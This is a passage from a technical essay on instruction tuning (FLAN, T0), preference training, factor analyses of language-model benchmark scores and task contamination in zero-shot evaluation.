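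FLAN is therefore several models trained the same way, each tested on tasks left out of its fine-tuning. This is a stricter test than any McCann and colleagues ran on MQAN, though the pretraining text could still have contained examples of the held-out tasks.

Each row of the table below averages the published scores on three test sets. The translations are between English and French, German or Romanian, and the inference scores come from the three rounds of ANLI. "Untuned" is the model that FLAN started from.

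| Task | Untuned, no examples | Untuned, with examples | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, with examples | FLAN, no examples | Dedicated systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into English (BLEU) | 12.6 | 36.3 | 22.8 | 39.8 | 37.0 | 37.8 |
| Translation from English (BLEU) | 7.5 | 27.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 | 24.4 | 41.8 |
| Inference (accuracy) | 39.6 | 39.1 | 34.8 | 37.0 | 46.2 | 49.7 |

FLAN translated about as well without examples as the untuned model did with them. The untuned model could already translate, and instruction tuning replaced the examples as a way to draw on that ability. This fits the account by Xie and colleagues, in which a prompt selects a task the model has already learned.

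On inference, by contrast, examples did not help the untuned model, but instruction tuning raised its accuracy by almost 7 points, even though FLAN had not been trained on inference or paraphrase tasks. Some of that gain may come from the change in prompt wording, since Wei and colleagues tested the untuned model with GPT-3's prompts rather than their own questions.

FLAN beat GPT-3 prompted without examples on 20 of the 25 datasets compared. That count uses the best template for each dataset, chosen using labelled examples, so it slightly overstates FLAN's performance. The choice mattered most on CommitmentBank, a small inference dataset, where FLAN averaged 64.1 per cent across templates but scored 83.9 per cent with the chosen one.

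### What made instruction tuning work

To test whether breadth helped, Wei and colleagues held out the inference, factual question and common-sense reasoning clusters, and fine-tuned on one to seven of the others, adding them in order of size.

| Clusters | Datasets | Average on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (summarisation) | 11 | 49.9 |
| 2 (adding translation) | 20 | 55.0 |
| 3 (adding reading comprehension) | 26 | 59.3 |
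| 4 (adding sentiment) | 30 | 59.2 |
| 5 (adding turning data into text) | 34 | 60.8 |
| 6 (adding pronoun resolution) | 37 | 61.9 |
| 7 | 39 | 63.5 |

Scores on tasks outside the training clusters rose as clusters were added, and were still rising at seven. This is better evidence for the value of breadth than decaNLP could provide, because the test tasks stayed the same while the training tasks grew more varied. However, about two thirds of the gain came with translation and reading comprehension, and sentiment added nothing. Because Wei and colleagues added the clusters in only one order, the effect of the number of clusters cannot be separated from the effects of the particular tasks or the number of datasets. Reading comprehension, for example, is clearly similar to answering factual questions.

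The instructions themselves also mattered. In another experiment, the team fine-tuned models with full instructions, with only the dataset's name, or with no instruction, and the models given full instructions did best on held-out tasks. Mueller and colleagues later found that a meaningless label worked slightly better than varied descriptions on GLUE. The results are compatible because Mueller's models had been trained on the tasks they were tested on, whereas a label gives no information about what to do on an unfamiliar task.

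Instruction tuning did not help on every task. On seven common-sense and pronoun tasks that amount to completing a text, FLAN beat the untuned model on only three. On one of the other four, filling a gap in a news story, accuracy fell from 87.8 to 67.8 per cent. Instructions add nothing to such tasks because the model only has to continue the text.

Wei and colleagues also repeated the experiment with models of 422 million to 137 billion parameters. Instruction tuning raised scores on held-out tasks for the two largest models (68 and 137 billion) but lowered them for models with 8 billion or fewer. They tentatively suggest that learning the roughly 40 training tasks used up a small model's capacity, while a large model had room left to learn how to follow instructions in general.

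### T0: many prompts and a smaller model

Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) soon cast doubt on that explanation in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*. They applied much the same method to T5 and found gains with as few as 3 billion parameters. Their main model, T0, has 11 billion. They held out four tasks from training (inference, pronoun resolution, sentence completion, and choosing between the senses of a word) and tested a single model on all of them, whereas FLAN needed a new model for each cluster. They chose inference partly because most people can do it without being trained to.

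Thirty-six contributors in eight countries wrote T0's prompts after an open call to researchers, and the collection grew to 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets. The only firm requirements were that a fluent English speaker unfamiliar with the task could understand the prompt and that it did not involve counting or numbering. Some prompts are plain, such as "If {Premise} is true, is it also true that {Hypothesis}?" One casts the user as an administrator of the website Quora who needs to know whether two posts contain the same question and can be merged. A summarisation prompt gives an article followed by "How would you rephrase that in a few words?"

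| Comparison | Result for T0 |
|---|---|
| The same model before multitask training, with the same prompts | Better on all 11 held-out datasets |
| GPT-3 without examples (16 times as large) | As good or better on 9 of 11 |
| FLAN (over 10 times as large) | Better on two datasets, similar on two, worse on two |

The comparison in the top row fills a gap in the FLAN experiments. T0 and the model it started from received the same questions, so the wording cannot explain why T0 did better. T0 beat GPT-3 on every inference dataset, while the starting model did not beat GPT-3 on inference. Apparently, phrasing the question more naturally was not enough by itself, and the model also had to learn from other tasks how to answer questions.

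Sanh and colleagues also varied the number of prompts. With one prompt per dataset, their model already scored well above the untuned model on held-out tasks. Raising the average to 5.7 prompts improved the median score on 8 of the 11 datasets and made results depend less on wording on 7. Adding prompts that reversed the task brought further gains on 9 datasets. Hudson and Al Moubayed had found that varied questions made MQAN less sensitive to rewording on tasks it had been trained on, and here the benefit extended to tasks the model had not been trained on.

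Adding more datasets, by contrast, raised the median scores but did not reliably make the model less sensitive to a prompt's wording. GPT-3 was more sensitive to wording than the team's model on the one dataset where the team compared them, a two-way inference test. Its accuracy was close to chance on nine of the ten prompts.

Sanh and colleagues suggest two reasons why a 3-billion-parameter model benefited when Google's 8-billion-parameter model had suffered. T5 had first learned by filling in missing words, which they consider a much more effective form of pretraining, and their prompts were more varied than FLAN's. They did not test either explanation. Either way, the harm to small models came from one training recipe, not from a general minimum size for following instructions.

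Webson, one of the lead contributors to the T0 paper, had questioned in his work with Pavlick whether models use the meaning of their instructions. The paper therefore claims only that prompts help with new tasks and takes no position on why.

### From right answers to preferred answers

FLAN and T0 learned from datasets that researchers had built to test language skills, and nearly all of these datasets have reference answers. A chat assistant user may want a polite letter to a landlord or an explanation of a tax form. Such requests have many good answers, and training a model to reproduce one would penalise it for writing another just as good. Preference training deals with this by having people compare answers.

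In the usual version, a developer first fine-tunes a language model on requests with answers that people have written. The model then writes several answers to each new request, and people indicate which they prefer. From these choices, the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score r. For a request x with preferred answer a and rejected answer b, its loss is

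−log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference in scores into a probability that people would prefer a. If a scores 2 points more than b, that probability is 88 per cent. If the two score the same, it is 50 per cent.

Finally, the developer uses reinforcement learning to make highly scored answers more likely. A penalty usually keeps the model close to its starting point, since it can otherwise drift towards odd text that happens to score well. OpenAI was already selling access to a version of GPT-3 called the Instruct Series when Wei and colleagues published FLAN. Wei and colleagues noted that its goals appeared similar to their own. OpenAI described its preference training in a paper on InstructGPT in early 2022. That November, it released ChatGPT, which it had trained in a similar way.

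Recasting a task as question answering leaves the reference answer unchanged, while preference training replaces it with a judgement about which of two answers is better. That judgement can reflect tone, length and helpfulness, which exact match and BLEU do not measure. Unlike a reference answer, however, it may favour a fluent summary that gets the facts wrong if the people comparing summaries do not check them against the article.

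### Against dedicated systems

Wei and colleagues acknowledged that on most datasets, models fine-tuned on the task still beat FLAN. The gap varied greatly among translation, inference and summarisation. Their figures are from 2021, and general models have become far stronger since.

FLAN translated into English much better than out of it. Into English, it averaged 37.0 BLEU and the dedicated systems 37.8, while GPT-3 with examples was ahead of both. From English, FLAN was 17 points behind the dedicated systems. It did worst when translating into Romanian, scoring 16.9 compared with 38.5, although it scored 36.1 from Romanian into English. Wei and colleagues attribute this imbalance to pretraining text that was about 90 per cent English and to a tokenizer (which splits text into words and parts of words) designed for English. GPT-2 had shown the same imbalance with French. A general model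 of this kind could understand a language much better than it could write it, and would probably do worse with languages that have even less text on the web.

Results on inference depended on the test set. On a two-way test drawn from the early entailment contests, FLAN scored 78.3 per cent and a fine-tuned T5 scored 92.5. On the three rounds of ANLI, BERT scored 57.4, 48.3 and 43.5 per cent after training on the task. FLAN, without that training, scored 47.7, 43.9 and 47.0, beating BERT only in the third round. BERT had about 1/400 as many parameters, so for anyone who needed only an inference model, it was more accurate overall and needed much less computation to run. Neither model was close to solving inference in general, since a fine-tuned model could do very well on one inference dataset and get about half the items wrong on another.

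Neither FLAN nor T0 was tested on summarisation as an unseen task. T0's developers included summarisation in its training. Wei and colleagues trained FLAN on 11 summarisation datasets but did not test it on them, because most of the articles are longer than the 1,024 tokens that FLAN could read.

The T5 experiments give a reason to be wary of ROUGE, the usual score for summaries. When Raffel and colleagues compared mixtures of tasks and ways to use four times the computation, single models scored between 18.8 and 19.7 on summarisation but between 63.4 and 78.0 on SuperGLUE. The better models probably did write better summaries. Once a model writes fluently about the right subject, much of the remaining difference in ROUGE may depend on which words the writer of the reference summary happened to choose. Factual errors like those in GPT-2's summaries also barely affect ROUGE, though people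 can catch them by comparing a summary with its article.

Dedicated systems were also cheaper to run. Wei and colleagues list the cost of running a 137-billion-parameter model among FLAN's limitations. A company with one task, many labelled examples and a large volume of text to process had good reason to fine-tune a small model. A general model made more sense when the tasks kept changing or there were no labelled examples.

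### What remained of decaNLP

Wei and colleagues describe their instructions as similar to the questions Kumar and McCann used. They say their own work aimed at new tasks, while the earlier work mostly aimed at learning several tasks together and generally did not try to use the knowledge in a pretrained model.

FLAN and T0 kept two features of decaNLP. Users still state the task in words, and the network still has no parameters reserved for a particular task. T5's prefixes had been less like plain language, but instruction tuning returned to it and used many wordings per task, where decaNLP had often used one.

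FLAN and T0 dropped the Decathlon's fixed set of ten tasks. Each used 62 datasets, and their developers tested the models on tasks kept out of training, whereas MQAN's main score came from tasks it had been trained on. Both also started from pretrained models, while MQAN was trained from scratch and had to learn German from TED talks and pronouns from 80 examples. Neither project kept the Decathlon's summed score. Sanh and colleagues reported the median over prompts for each dataset separately, and Wei and colleagues averaged scores across related tasks but never added BLEU to accuracy for an overall total.

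## Does success on many tasks come from one general ability?

A model can be general in three senses. It can do many tasks (breadth), do them through one shared ability (common ability), or learn new tasks from little experience (adaptability). A model can have one of these without the others. For example, a program that only passes each question to one of ten separate networks has breadth but no common ability.

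McCann's team and Radford's team both wanted general systems rather than specialised ones, and they mostly measured breadth, as with the decaScore. McCann's team also inferred that MQAN had learned to share its parameters between tasks, which is close to claiming a common ability. They tested its adaptability by fine-tuning it on Czech.

Even breadth is hard to measure with a collection of benchmarks. In 2021 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues criticised researchers for treating such collections as measures of general progress. Any collection contains a finite set of tasks that somebody chose, so a high total score measures success on those tasks.

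Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, still defend breadth as the thing to evaluate, and want researchers to stop looking for an intelligence behind it. They define the generality of a model M as its expected score,

E(M) = 𝔼[f_M(t)], with t drawn from Q,

where f_M(t) is the model's score on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q is the distribution that tasks come from. They contrast this with "realism", the view that every score depends on a hidden property I(M) of the model. In their thought experiment, engineers build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One engineer trains a robot on all three games and succeeds. Another looks for a general "athletic intelligence" and fails, because the games make incompatible demands. The example shows that an engineer can pursue breadth without believing in a common ability. But it assumes that the demands conflict, so it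 is no evidence that language tasks lack a common ability.

The definition also leaves Raji's problem unsolved, because somebody has to choose Q. Dhar and colleagues state that testing n tasks with m questions each gives an error proportional to 1/√(nm). But an earlier line of their proof contains a separate 1/√n term. This term depends only on the number of tasks sampled, so asking more questions on each task can't reduce it.

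Dhar and colleagues also propose a second measure, 1/S, where S is the spread of a model's successes over levels of difficulty:

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh.

Here ψ(h) is the success rate at difficulty h, and h̄ is the average difficulty of what the model solves. This measure can give a narrower model a higher score. A model that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder scores 3.5, while one that solves everything up to difficulty 10 scores 0.11.

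Testing adaptability requires new tasks, as the AI researcher François Chollet has argued. To look for a single ability shared across tasks, researchers have mostly borrowed a method from psychology.

### How correlated tests reduce to one dimension

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single variable to explain this, general intelligence or g. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that one dimension typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in people's test scores. He adds that psychologists use "general intelligence" to describe correlations between abilities, not simply the number of abilities. Researchers apply this analysis to language models by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a mental test.

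Suppose many models take three tests, in translation, summarisation and inference, and the scores on every pair of tests have a correlation of 0.8. (A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they have no linear relation.) Rescaling each test's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 makes the total variance 3.

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most between models, under the rule that the squared weights add up to 1. Here the best weights are equal, at 1/√3 each, and the variance of the sum is

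λ₁ = (3 + 6 × 0.8)/3 = 2.6.

The remaining variance comes from differences between tests. The difference between translation and summarisation, with weights of 1/√2 and −1/√2, has a variance of (1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8)/2 = 0.2, and a second independent contrast has the same variance. These two variances and the first dimension's 2.6 are the eigenvalues of the correlation table. The first dimension therefore accounts for 2.6/3, or 87 per cent, of the total variance. For K tests that all correlate at r, the first eigenvalue is 1 + (K − 1)r.

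Factor analysis is a close relative that allows for peculiarities of each test. It assumes that

x = Lf + e,

where x is a model's list of scores, f holds its hidden factors, L holds the loadings (how strongly each test depends on each factor), and e is the part specific to each test, such as confusing wording. In the example, one factor with a loading of √0.8, or 0.89, on every test reproduces the correlations exactly. It explains 80 per cent of the total variance and leaves 20 per cent to the individual tests. So the same data give 87 per cent by one method and 80 by the other, or 100 if the researcher counts only the variance that the tests share.

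Both methods discard the average score on each test. Models that fail nearly every test could therefore produce as dominant a general factor as models that pass nearly every test, so a general factor does not measure breadth.

### Five studies of language models

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a collection of benchmarks that includes question answering, summarisation and sentiment analysis. They found three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, and concluded that language models' capabilities are multidimensional.

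That conclusion is more compatible with a general factor than it sounds. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, reports that the comprehension factor correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, so a single principal component would account for more than half of the variance. The sample was also small for a three-factor model, and the model's fit fell well short of the usual standard in social science.

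Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample. According to Kearns, they took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard of open models and removed redundant ones, leaving 591. They tried to sort 12 tests into the categories of a theory of human abilities, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but could not get an acceptable fit. The scores did fit a structure with one general factor behind all 12 tests, with an average loading of 0.81, and a smaller factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge. The general factor explained 66 per cent of the variance. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call it achievement rather than intelligence, because the tests mostly measure what a model has already learned.

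In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) repeated the analysis with 156 models and ten harder benchmarks, including programming, graduate-level science and software tool use. One factor explained 75 per cent of the variance. Its loadings ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a science test.

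Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, but only 19 had results on all five of his main benchmarks. The benchmarks cover general knowledge (MMLU), school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), programming (HumanEval) and science (GPQA Diamond). One principal component accounted for 90 per cent of the variance in scores.

He writes at one point that all 28 correlations among six benchmarks are positive, but six benchmarks form only 15 pairs. The 28 correlations come from a different set of eight benchmarks, and they range from 0.42 to 0.96, with an average of 0.82. That average leaves out the weakest pair, HumanEval and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), which are in the set of six and correlate at only 0.04. Every correlation in both sets is positive.

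Kearns had the largest sample, with scores for 4,395 open models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a multiple-choice benchmark of puzzles and reasoning problems. A standard factor analysis gave one dominant factor and four smaller ones.

| Study | Models | Tests | Largest factor | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% | Variance that the tests share |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% | Total variance, by factor analysis |
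| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% | Total variance, by factor analysis |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | Total variance, by principal components |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% | Variance that the tests share |

Krakauer compares his 90 per cent with Ilić and Gignac's 66, but the two figures come from different methods (last column). With 12 tests and an average correlation of 0.73, the first principal component of Ilić and Gignac's data would account for at least 75 per cent of the variance.

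The choice of tests and models can matter even more. When Krakauer added MMLU-Pro to his five benchmarks, only nine models had complete results, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 62 per cent. His 19 models also ranged from Llama 2, an open model from 2023, to reasoning models released in late 2024 and early 2025. A wide range of overall strength raises all the correlations, much as tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and running speed would correlate strongly among children aged five to fifteen. This is probably one reason the figures are higher for models than for people.

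### How the pattern arises without a general ability

In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that test scores can correlate positively without a general ability. In his account, each test draws on a sample of many small, independent abilities, and two tests correlate because their samples overlap.

Suppose reading, arithmetic and knowledge of facts are independent skills of equal importance. One test needs reading and arithmetic, another reading and facts, and a third arithmetic and facts. Each pair of tests has one skill in common, so each pair correlates at 0.5. The correlation matrix has eigenvalues of 2, 0.5 and 0.5, so the first dimension accounts for 67 per cent of the variance, about as much as Ilić and Gignac's general factor. A one-factor model would fit these correlations perfectly, even though no single skill is needed for all three tests.

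A larger version reproduces the figures in the earlier example. Suppose there are 100 small abilities and each test uses 80 of them, picked at random. Two tests will share about 64, which gives a correlation of 64/80, or 0.8. Ten such tests would have only about 11 of the 100 abilities in common, yet the first dimension would account for 82 per cent of the variance.

Dhar and colleagues rely on this kind of explanation. They argue, by Occam's razor, that if overlapping demands can account for the correlations, researchers should leave intelligence out. That is a fair reason not to infer a general ability from correlations alone, but it is not evidence against one, because both accounts predict the same correlations.

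Krakauer distinguishes a statistical g, which summarises the correlations, from a causal g, which would explain them. Suppose twenty companies each sell a program made of ten separate networks, one for each task, and the richer companies train all ten of their networks better. Scores on the ten tasks would correlate strongly across the twenty programs, and factor analysis would find one dominant factor. That factor would be a statistical g, but it would reflect the companies' budgets rather than an ability shared by the networks.

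Factor analysis would also miss a mechanism shared across tasks if every model had it to the same degree, because factor analysis works only on differences between models. Finding out whether one mechanism serves many tasks requires experiments on the inside of a network, such as disabling a component and checking which tasks the network does worse on.

Size has the same effect on real models as the budgets in this example. Across the four models in the GPT-2 paper, which differ mainly in size, accuracy on LAMBADA correlates at 0.99 with accuracy on the names in the Children's Book Test. Training compute and data also tend to raise scores on many tests together, and most developers train on largely the same web pages.

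A larger network might do better on every test because it has more of some common ability, or because it is better at many separate skills. A correlation between size and test scores fits both explanations, so it doesn't rule out a common ability.

Another difficulty is that many models are closely related. Kearns's models come from a leaderboard whose 4,576 entries represent only 64 architectures, and developers often fine-tune the same base model many times. These variants are not independent samples, so a few successful families can shape the correlations. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* addresses this by treating the base model as a common cause of its variants' scores. Using more than 1,500 models and six benchmarks, it identifies three linked factors, in which general problem-solving influences the ability to follow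 instructions, which in turn influences mathematical reasoning. This is compatible with a general ability at the start of the chain, but the causal links were inferred from a statistical analysis of existing scores, not from experiments that changed one ability and measured the effect on the others.

### Removing time and size

Krakauer tested whether the general factor only reflected progress over time by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores against release date and analysing how far each model lay above or below it. Release date accounted for 47 to 72 per cent of the variation in scores on individual benchmarks. After this trend was removed, all ten pairs of benchmarks still correlated positively, and the first component accounted for 77 per cent of the variance, down from 90. Models that scored above the trend on one benchmark therefore tended to do so on the others. This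 could also happen if some developers had larger computing budgets than their competitors.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened since early 2024 as developers began to specialise. On four benchmarks, the first component's share was 92 per cent for eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80 per cent for seven from the following months, and 64 per cent for four from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer acknowledges that nobody can test the last figure statistically, because there are only as many models as benchmarks. Correlations also fall when models are closer together in strength or score near the top of a benchmark's scale, so even a real decline would not necessarily mean that developers had specialised.

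Some of his other evidence for a growing number of dimensions is weaker than it looks. He measures the effective number of dimensions as

d = (∑λₖ)² / ∑λₖ²,

which is 1 if a single dimension carries everything and K if all K dimensions are equal. He states that d rose from 1.3 to 1.9 on the five benchmarks as reasoning models arrived. But if the first component carries 90 per cent of the variance, as it does for his full set of 19 models, d cannot be higher than 1.23, the figure he gives elsewhere.

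He also subtracted the general component from the scores and found that seven of the ten correlations between the remaining scores were negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as a sign that models gain one ability at the expense of another, but the subtraction alone would produce nearly the same average. Once the common part is gone, a model that is above its own average on one test must be below it on others, and with K similar tests the average correlation becomes −1/(K − 1), or −0.25 for five. The individual pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53), which suggests two groups of related skills beneath the general factor.

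Kearns tested the effect of size more directly. He objected that the usual factor analysis leaves out a model's number of parameters, so the dominant factor may be a stand-in for size. In his alternative, the "structured capabilities model", size influences the hidden abilities, which in turn influence the scores. He also replaced the straight-line relation between ability and score with an S-shaped curve, because a multiple-choice score can't fall much below guessing or rise above 100 per cent. Instead of one dominant factor with 72 per cent of the shared variance, his model found three factors with 41, 36 and 14 per cent. Kearns concluded that size had created the illusion of a general factor.

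His own figures suggest that the S-shaped curve, rather than size, broke up the dominant factor. When he used the curve without including size, the three largest factors had 41, 37 and 14 per cent, almost exactly the same split as with size included. His models also allow the factors to correlate with one another, so whatever the tests have in common can still appear as a correlation between factors.

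Model size accounts for much of the general factor, but not all of it. The number of parameters explained 47 per cent of the variation in the dominant factor in Kearns's standard analysis, and 25 per cent in Ilić and Gignac's. When Kearns removed the effect of size from each subtask, the average correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. The number of parameters is an imperfect measure of scale, though, because a small model trained on a lot of text can outperform a larger one trained on less. Allowing for training compute and data might reduce the correlations further.

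### Predicting scores on other tests

A general factor would be more than a summary if it predicted results on tests that played no part in estimating it. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues tried this in 2024 with what they call observational scaling laws. As Kearns describes the work, they took 77 models and seven benchmarks and found that the first principal component carried about 80 per cent of the variance and the first three together 96.7 per cent. They then predicted a model's score on another task from its position s on those three components:

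score ≈ σ(βᵀs + α),

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, β says how much the task depends on each component, and α reflects how easy it is. They fitted the formula to weaker models and used it to predict stronger ones. It was more accurate than predictions from the number of parameters or the amount of training compute, even on some tasks where ability had seemed to appear suddenly at a certain size.

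Kearns ran a similar test on his 19 subtasks. He left out one subtask at a time and estimated each model's abilities from the other 18. He then fitted the relation between those abilities and scores on the missing subtask, using the lowest 80 per cent of the scores, and predicted the highest 20 per cent. The average squared error was 1.16 with his own factors, 1.47 with principal components like Ruan's, and 3.56 with model size alone. His factors' advantage over principal components was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70 per cent of it came from a single subtask.

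The comparison with size is more informative, because both sets of estimated abilities gave a smaller error than size on all 19 subtasks. Scores on other tests therefore contain information about a model that its number of parameters does not. Some of that information may reflect skill with the format, since all 19 subtasks are multiple-choice questions from one benchmark, and a model that is good at picking the right letter would do better on all of them.

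Epoch AI, a research institute, goes a step further and places models and benchmarks on one common scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its formula gives each model a single capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, and the expected score is

σ(a(C − D)).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The index can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as results from other models connect the benchmarks. This is useful because developers stop reporting old benchmarks once scores approach 100 per cent. But the index assumes that capability has one dimension, so it would give each model a single number even if two unrelated abilities produced the scores. Only large errors in the predicted scores would reveal the problem.

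Good predictions do not require a single general ability. Ruan and colleagues based theirs on three components. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*, a system called ADeLe predicts results from a profile of 18 dimensions, including attention, reasoning and how unusual a task is. Its developers found that models have distinct patterns of strengths and weaknesses. Prediction would work even for the twenty companies with their separate networks, since a company that did well on nine tasks would probably do well on the tenth. Successful prediction can show only that performance on different tests is regular enough for a few numbers to be useful.

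Those numbers may stop being useful when a test differs enough from the ones used to produce them. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models from 2025 a set of visual puzzles in the style of Raven's matrices, an intelligence test in which people work out the missing picture in a grid. Scores on the puzzles had almost no correlation (0.09) with the models' average on 11 standard benchmarks, though with only ten models the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. Qwen3-VL-235B, an open model, solved 49 per cent of the puzzles and GPT-5 only 28 per cent, while people solve about 81 per cent. When the team combined these puzzles with text versions and with tests of working memory and mental flexibility, the total score had a correlation of 0.86 with the benchmark average.

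## Can these models handle new tasks, or mainly tasks they have seen?

A general factor describes how scores on existing tests rise and fall together, so it cannot show how a model would handle a task it has never practised. Chollet (2019) argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that a test of intelligence should measure this ability. He thought a high score on a known task was poor evidence of it, because developers can raise the score with more training data or built-in knowledge.

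### Skill that developers can buy

Developers can make a system more skilled at a task by building in knowledge of the task or by adding training data. Chollet's extreme example is a program that stores an enormous table of situations, with the right action for each, and handles a new situation by looking up the closest match. With unlimited training data, this program could play any video game well, but it would still fail in a situation unlike those in its table.

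People need planning, memory and the ability to learn to play chess well, so a strong human player probably has those abilities. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used a shortcut that worked only for chess and similar board games. Chollet's more recent example is OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of the video game Dota 2 and beat top players at a version with 16 characters instead of more than 100. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

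Adding more tasks to a benchmark does not test whether a model can handle new ones if developers know all the tasks in advance and can prepare for them. Chollet made this criticism of GLUE, and it also applies to decaNLP. He distinguished between local generalisation (new examples of a known task), broad generalisation (unforeseen situations within a wide category, such as household chores) and extreme generalisation (new tasks that share only abstract features with old ones). MQAN's decaScore measures only local generalisation. FLAN's evaluation went further by testing the model on clusters of tasks that were held out of its instruction tuning.

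Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. At the centre of his formula is the ratio

GD / (P + E).

GD, the generalisation difficulty, is the share of a solution that the system must work out beyond what the training examples provide. P, for priors, is the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and E, for experience, is the relevant information it receives during training. Suppose two systems with priors of 0.1 reach the same skill on a task with a difficulty of 0.6. If one needs experience of 0.2 and the other 0.8, their ratios of GD to P + E are 2 and 0.67, so the first counts as three times as intelligent on this task. The full formula weights each task by its value and averages over many tasks and many possible courses of training. Chollet defined these quantities by the lengths of the shortest possible programs, which nobody can compute in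 general, so the formula can guide the design of tests but can't be used to score a model.

One objection is that users may not care how a model acquired its skill. A hospital needs accurate translations of its letters, whether the model learned from ten examples or ten billion. Chollet accepts this, and calls task performance a perfectly good measure when the task, exactly as specified, is all anyone wants from the system. His measure is useful to people who expect their tasks to change or who cannot foresee them.

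Another objection is that intelligence, in the everyday sense, may be more than efficient learning. A speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, raises this doubt but accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence. Even if the objection is right, Chollet's tests still measure adaptability, which is the kind of general skill that matters here.

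The idea is harder to apply to language models. The formula counts only relevant priors and experience, so even a vast amount of web text would not count against a model on a puzzle unrelated to it. But for most language tasks, nobody can say how much of the training text was relevant, and many developers do not publish their training data. Researchers have therefore looked for tasks that a model cannot have practised, or have given every model the same practice.

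### Items seen in training and tasks seen in training

Suppose a test of inference includes the premise "A woman is selling bread at the market" and the hypothesis "Someone is selling food". If the training data contains that pair and its label, which is item contamination, the model may reproduce a memorized label. If the training data contains thousands of other labelled pairs but not this one, the model has to infer the answer, but it has already been trained on the task. Li and Flanigan (2023) pointed out in *Task Contamination* that a test of such a model is not really zero-shot or few-shot.

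When OpenAI checked for overlap between GPT-2's training data and its tests, it looked only for individual test items. Current checks are more thorough but have the same purpose. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 problems from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meanings. This can catch a reworded problem, but it is not meant to remove practice at the same kind of work, which training data is supposed to provide.

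### Tests newer than the training data

Li and Flanigan looked for task contamination by comparing datasets released before each model's training data was collected with datasets released after. They tested 12 models, including five versions of GPT-3 and the first LLaMA, on 16 classification datasets that covered tasks such as inference and sentiment. The dataset was older than the model's training data in 136 of the 192 model-dataset pairs and newer in the other 56. The baseline was to give every item the most common label.

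Models beat this baseline significantly more often on the older datasets. The newer datasets do not seem to have been harder, because models fine-tuned on each dataset did equally well on old and new ones. Li and Flanigan then set aside five of the 56 newer pairs because they showed signs of contamination. The model did significantly better than the baseline in only one of the remaining 51.

That last figure probably understates what the models could do with new tasks. To look for contamination, Li and Flanigan asked each model to write examples of the task and counted any suitable example, even one that was not in the dataset. A model could produce one just by understanding the request. The five pairs they set aside all involved the three newest OpenAI models, which were the most likely to be able to do this. The open models scored close to the baseline on older datasets too, so their failure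 on newer ones is little evidence that they lacked practice.

Changes between versions of GPT-3 are better evidence. From text-davinci-001 to text-davinci-002, average scores rose on datasets from before 2021 and fell on later ones. A general improvement in following instructions should have raised both. Li and Flanigan also searched the fine-tuning data of Alpaca and Vicuna, two models derived from LLaMA. Alpaca's data contained eight examples of film-review sentiment, and Alpaca scored 14.6 points above LLaMA on that task. But Alpaca's largest gain, 24.2 points, came on a dataset for which they found no examples, so task examples cannot be the only reason for the gains.

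All these models date from 2020 to early 2023, and the best were far weaker than today's models. The results are a reason to doubt early claims of zero-shot skill, including some about GPT-3, but they cannot show how current models handle new tasks.

### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, assumed that nobody can prevent or reliably detect training on the tested task. They therefore gave all models the same training on the task before comparing them again. They compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban such training, and it became common.

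They took 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023, around the time that developers began to report mixing instructions and questions into pretraining. To compare models with equal computing budgets, they fitted

A = α·max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

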